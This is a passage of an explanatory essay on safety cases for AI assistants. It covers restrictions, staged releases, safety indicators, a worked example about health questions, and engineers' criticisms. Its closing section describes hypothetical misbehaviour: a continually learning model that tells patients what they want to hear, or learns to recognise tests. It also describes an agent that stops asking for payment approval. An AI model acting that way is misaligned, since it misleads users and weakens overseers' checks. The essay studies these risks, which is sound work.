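Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments and later ones to need something else. They also pointed out that arguments about safeguards or a model's good behaviour don't have well-established methods yet, and that models will be more dangerous by the time developers depend on these arguments.

### Restrictions that keep an assumption true

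The developer of the invented assistant assumed that hardly anyone would go beyond 30 messages. It could make this true by ending every conversation at 30 messages. More generally, a developer can control who has access, filter certain requests or answers, or design the product so that it can't do certain things. Each restriction requires evidence that it works.

Design restrictions give the firmest support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a system with no access to an outside network can't send sensitive data over it. This argument covers every possible request, but it no longer applies if a customer connects the model to a network through the customer's own software. The limit of 30 messages has a similar weakness, because a user can paste a summary into a new conversation and carry on.

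Filters have to recognise a use to block it, so they miss some cases and wrongly block others. Suppose that medical questions reach 15% of the assistant's traffic and a filter blocks 95% of them. The medical conversations it missed would be 0.75% of all traffic. At the old error rate of 1 in 2,000, they would add about 0.4 seriously harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, compared with 7.5 without the filter. The total would still exceed the original claim's limit of 1 per 100,000, because other subjects already accounted for all of it. If the filter also wrongly blocked 1% of non-medical conversations, it would block more of these than the number of medical ones it missed. Blocking also leaves users worse off when the answer would have been good and they have no doctor to ask.

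Determined attackers are harder to stop. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of another model released six months earlier. A claim about how much effort an attack takes is therefore easier to defend than a claim that no attack will succeed.

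Restrictions work best against new tools, delegated autonomy and very long conversations, because the product can limit them. They can keep out new kinds of users if the developer can check who people are. They are weaker against new purposes, because a filter has to detect them, and they offer little protection once people can download a model and run it without the developer's software.

### Releasing a model in stages

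In a staged release, the developer increases the number of users, or what the system may do for them, only when evidence from the previous stage supports it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes two common forms. In a shadow release, the new version processes real requests but users don't receive its results. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version. The developer sets criteria in advance for continuing or going back, and can make them stricter for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that can only read.

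A simple formula gives the harm that a developer accepts before it detects and stops a fault:

harm = conversations per week × harm rate × delay in weeks

Suppose the invented assistant handles 10 million conversations a week at full release, and a fault causes 5 seriously harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. If the developer takes three weeks to stop it, users receive 1,500 such answers at full release, or 15 if only 1% of users have access.

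But the delay would probably be longer in the smaller release, because fewer users produce fewer reports. Suppose people report one harmful answer in ten, and the developer acts on the fifth report, then takes a week to confirm the fault and withdraw the new version. On average, the fifth report comes after 50 harmful answers, regardless of the number of users.

| Share of users | Harmful answers per week | Weeks until fifth report | Harmful answers before withdrawal |
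|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 10% | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 500 | 0.1 | 550 |

The smallest stage still causes the least harm, but it has to last about ten weeks. If it ended after four weeks, the developer would probably have only two reports and would go ahead with the release. Better detection helps more than a smaller stage would. If the developer's own graders found half of the harmful answers, the fifth detection would come after about 10 cases, and two weeks would be long enough.

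Developers can also use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand a release. After n conversations with no harmful answer, a next stage of m conversations could contain about 3m/n harmful answers. A stage ten times as large as the last could therefore contain about 30, and one twice as large about 6. This assumes that the developer would have noticed any harmful answer and that the new users resemble the earlier ones.

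Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version for driverless cars, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how likely the cars are to run without failure over a limited period ahead. The company deploys only as many cars as this prediction supports. If they drive safely, the predicted likelihood rises and the company can add more cars.

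Releasing in stages works well for changes that the developer controls, such as adding a tool, admitting a new group of users or letting an agent act without approval. It helps less with uses that users invent. People who volunteer for an early version may use it differently from those who come later, and a use that emerges six months after full release is open to all users at once. Some harms, such as dependence on the assistant, also develop too slowly to show up during a stage of reasonable length.

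### Indicators attached to each assumption

Engineers who work on automated vehicles can use safety performance indicators to notice when a safety case no longer matches what happens on the road. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators. Each one is a quantity measured in operation, with a threshold tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds.

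*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning, for example by counting how often a backup system takes over unexpectedly. The standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. After a violation, the company looks for the cause and chooses a response, from driving more slowly to keeping cars out of an area or taking the whole fleet off the road.

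*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) recommends that companies apply indicators to their assumptions as well as to the vehicle's performance. An AI developer can do the same for its assumptions about how its system will be used. Each assumption would need a quantity to measure, a threshold, an owner who must act, and a response set in advance. The table lists these for the invented assistant.

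| Usage assumption | Quantity | Threshold | Owner | Set response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions are rare | Share of conversations about health | 1% | Head of health safety | Test health answers within six weeks |
| Conversations are short | Share with more than 30 messages | 0.5% | Product manager | Limit length until longer tests are finished |
| Users try out code before relying on it | Share of surveyed users who don't | 10% | Head of coding | Add a testing step and recalculate the harm |
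| Attackers are no better than the red team | Expert hours needed to get past safeguards | 50 hours | Head of security | Block the method and repeat the red-team exercise |

Setting the response in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad number when acting on it would be expensive. Developers' current policies are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends Google DeepMind for saying that monitoring after release may lead it to update a safety case, but recommends more detail on what would require an update.

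A safety case with indicators has a fixed part and a changing part. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), the fixed part contains the arguments and safeguards, the changing part contains the measurements, and links show which measurement bears on which claim. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to frontier AI under the name "dynamic safety cases". Their proposal, as described by Lee and colleagues, is a partly automated system that connects claims to live measurements and helps people revise the argument when the AI system or its use changes.

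Lee and colleagues offer their own safety case pattern for a model that keeps changing. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. To support this claim, the developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators are still within preset limits. The pattern resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices, but it also includes measurements of use.

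Indicators can cover all six usage shifts if the developer can measure them, but a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. For example, the share of health questions might stay at 0.5% while the questions change from sleep to insulin. No list of indicators will cover every claim in a large safety case, and a warning may come too late to prevent harm. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious accident happens without a warning from any indicator, the developer should treat this as evidence that its set of indicators is inadequate.

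Safeguards can also remove the evidence needed to judge them. If a driverless car brakes for a hazard and doesn't crash, that doesn't show it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad explain that engineers have to use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. Similarly, after a developer starts blocking questions about drug doses, it no longer sees how users respond to the answers. It could still generate the blocked answers privately and have doctors grade them, but it wouldn't learn what patients would have done.

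### Revising the claim about health questions

In the original claim tree, the claim would have failed if other subjects' share of conversations had grown at all. Suppose instead that the developer did more general testing before release and can support an error rate of 1 in 4,000 on those subjects. Their share can then grow from 2% to 4% of conversations before the claim fails.

Suppose also that health made up 0.4% of conversations in the pilot and the remaining subjects 1.6%. Health can therefore reach 2.4%. If it grows steadily from 0.4% to 15% in six months, it doubles about every five weeks. It then passes the 1% threshold in week seven and reaches 2.4% in week thirteen, which leaves the developer six weeks to act.

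In week seven, the head of health safety records as a defeater that the error rate for general questions may not apply to health questions, which are a growing share of use. She then works out what evidence the claim would need if health reached 15% of conversations. The other subjects add 0.4 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, which leaves 0.6 for health. The error rate for health must then be no higher than 1 in 25,000, and by the rule of three, showing this takes 75,000 health tests with no harmful answers.

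The developer would like to count its old general tests towards that number. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how far such evidence can go in a favourable case. A driverless car has operated in a city through the winter, and the company wants to make a claim about the summer. Difficult conditions make up 9% of situations in summer and 14% in winter, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter replace only about 120 in summer.

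The benefit also levels off. With 200 clean situations in summer, 1,000 clean ones in winter raise the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter driving would add little. The assistant's developer has no comparable reason to think health questions are easier than general ones, so it decides to start again with 100,000 health conversations, sampled from real use and graded by models whose work doctors check.

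If the graders find no seriously harmful answers, the upper bound is about 1 in 33,000, and the developer restores the claim for a health share of up to 15%. It sets a new threshold somewhat below 15% and keeps the record of the defeater.

Another possibility is that the graders find 20 harmful answers, all among the 10,000 conversations about drug doses, which is an error rate of 1 in 500. If health questions make up 15% of all conversations, dose questions would make up 1.5%, and their errors would add 3 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, equal to the limit for the whole assistant. The other 90,000 conversations contain no harmful answers, so the upper bound on their error rate is 1 in 30,000.

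The developer can then **narrow** the claim to exclude advice on doses. To enforce this, it adds a filter that recognises dose questions and shows the official leaflet instead of writing an answer. If the filter recognises 95% of dose questions, the ones it misses add 0.15 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations at the measured error rate. Other health questions add at most 0.45, which brings the total to at most 0.6, exactly the amount allowed. But the measured rate, 20 errors in 10,000, is only an estimate, and the true rate could be nearly 50% higher. At that higher rate, the filter would have to recognise about 97% of dose questions, even when users rephrase them.

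If the 20 errors were instead spread across all kinds of health questions, no simple exclusion would help. If health questions made up 15% of use, they would add about 3 harmful answers per 100,000, and the developer would have to withdraw the claim. The developer could stop the assistant from answering health questions, keep them to a small share of use, or improve the model and test again. It could also ask its board to accept a higher risk because many users have no better source of advice, but it would need a new argument comparing the assistant with what those users would otherwise do.

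The developer also has to decide what to do during the six weeks of testing. At 10 million conversations a week, users would have about a million health conversations in that time. An error rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean about 200 seriously harmful answers. This is a strong reason to restrict dose questions as soon as the indicator passes its threshold, and relax the restriction later if the tests turn out well.

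The revision worked because someone had thought to measure health questions. For a use nobody has named, the developer would need a broader indicator, such as the share of conversations that fit none of its categories. The bound for unseen uses shows how much that share could matter.

### What safety engineers object to

Some safety engineers think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety case work on frontier AI is meant to justify releasing a model that already exists. They say an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with the first design decisions and record how the developer removed or reduced each hazard, who accepted the remaining risk, and what happened after release.

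This criticism applies to new uses. A developer that expects people to ask about medicine could prepare during training, by choosing better medical data or teaching the model to ask follow-up questions, instead of waiting to see how many bad answers the finished model gives. It could also keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and who is responsible for handling them. This might have drawn attention to sycophancy earlier.

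AI researchers can reply that they can't design their systems the same way. Engineers specify what a flight computer should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that AI safety cases must depend more on testing and discovery. Feakins and colleagues accept that some traditional methods won't transfer well, and that the AI literature already discusses monitoring after release and, more briefly, earlier stages of development. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, but testing a finished model can't replace decisions the developer should have made while training it.

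A more basic criticism is that writing a safety case encourages people to defend a conclusion they have already reached. Feakins and colleagues discuss a version of this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Yet even established industries have failed at this. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming a paper exercise.

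Habli and colleagues object that work on frontier AI usually begins with a model's capabilities and ignores the setting in which people will use it. They propose starting with the context and the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model. Their structure, called BIG for "balanced, integrated and grounded", combines an argument about ethical trade-offs, one about the wider system, and one about the AI model, with separate versions for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

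For example, a hospital might use a model to recommend treatment for sepsis. One hazard is that the model recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The clinical argument includes this hazard, and the technical argument shows how training penalises the model for such recommendations. If the hospital later used the same model for another illness, the safety case would make the change of context obvious.

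The approach is harder to apply to a chat assistant, which has no single context. One solution is for the model's developer to write the part of the safety case about the model's general abilities and safeguards, and for a hospital that builds a product on it to write the part about patients and staff. This would cover many business uses well. But when someone at home asks a consumer assistant about chest pain, there is no hospital to write the second part, so the developer would have to write it for each of the assistant's most important uses.

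Even a well-constructed argument leaves a decision-maker asking how confident to be in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of the hacking template with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, the calculation is

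0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the doubts gives the same result, since seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%. A whole safety case has many more parts, so each would need even higher confidence. In the invented assistant's claim tree, 95% confidence in each of the four smaller claims would give only about 81% confidence in the top claim.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the result depends on the structure of the argument. Several different arguments for the same claim could give more confidence than one chain in which every link must hold. They also found it hard to produce credible numbers, though trying to do so improved the safety case. They recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. A developer would decide which defeaters to investigate first by considering how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage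 the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

Constant updating creates problems of its own. Lee and colleagues warn that developers could have more operating data than they can review, that changing one part of an argument may require changes in many others, and that the tools and standards to automate this work don't exist yet. False alarms would add to the work. With 50 indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in any week, staff would have to investigate an average of one false alarm a week and might begin to ignore alarms.

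Language models could help draft the revisions, but Lee and colleagues report that they still have problems with accuracy and with tracing claims to evidence, so people would have to check the drafts. A developer can also save work by linking each indicator to only the claims that depend on it. In the worked example, the growth in health questions required new health tests, while the claims about writing and coding could stay as they were.

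### Models that learn while people use them

All four strategies are easier to apply because today's leading models don't normally learn from each conversation. Developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights kept changing during use. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion.

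Such an assistant might learn about attacks from security researchers with good intentions. It might also learn to refuse less often, because people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose. After six months, the original tests would no longer describe the current model. In the weighted sum, the failure rates r(u) would change along with the shares p(u), and each could affect the other. More health questions might make the assistant better at answering them, or teach it to give the answers patients want to hear.

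The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version and automatically retesting it when it exceeds those limits. Developers could also keep records of what the model learned, try to separate the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, or examine its internal workings for signs that its safeguards are weakening. None of these methods is fully developed, and frequent testing might teach the model to recognise tests.

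According to the article, learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models as of January 2026. But a product can already change while its weights stay fixed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* counts changes to an agent's instructions, tools, memory and document collections as forms of learning. It recommends keeping a separate version of each and repeating earlier failure tests after every update. For example, an agent that remembers its user always approves payments under £500 may stop asking for approval, and tests on an agent with an empty memory would not detect this.
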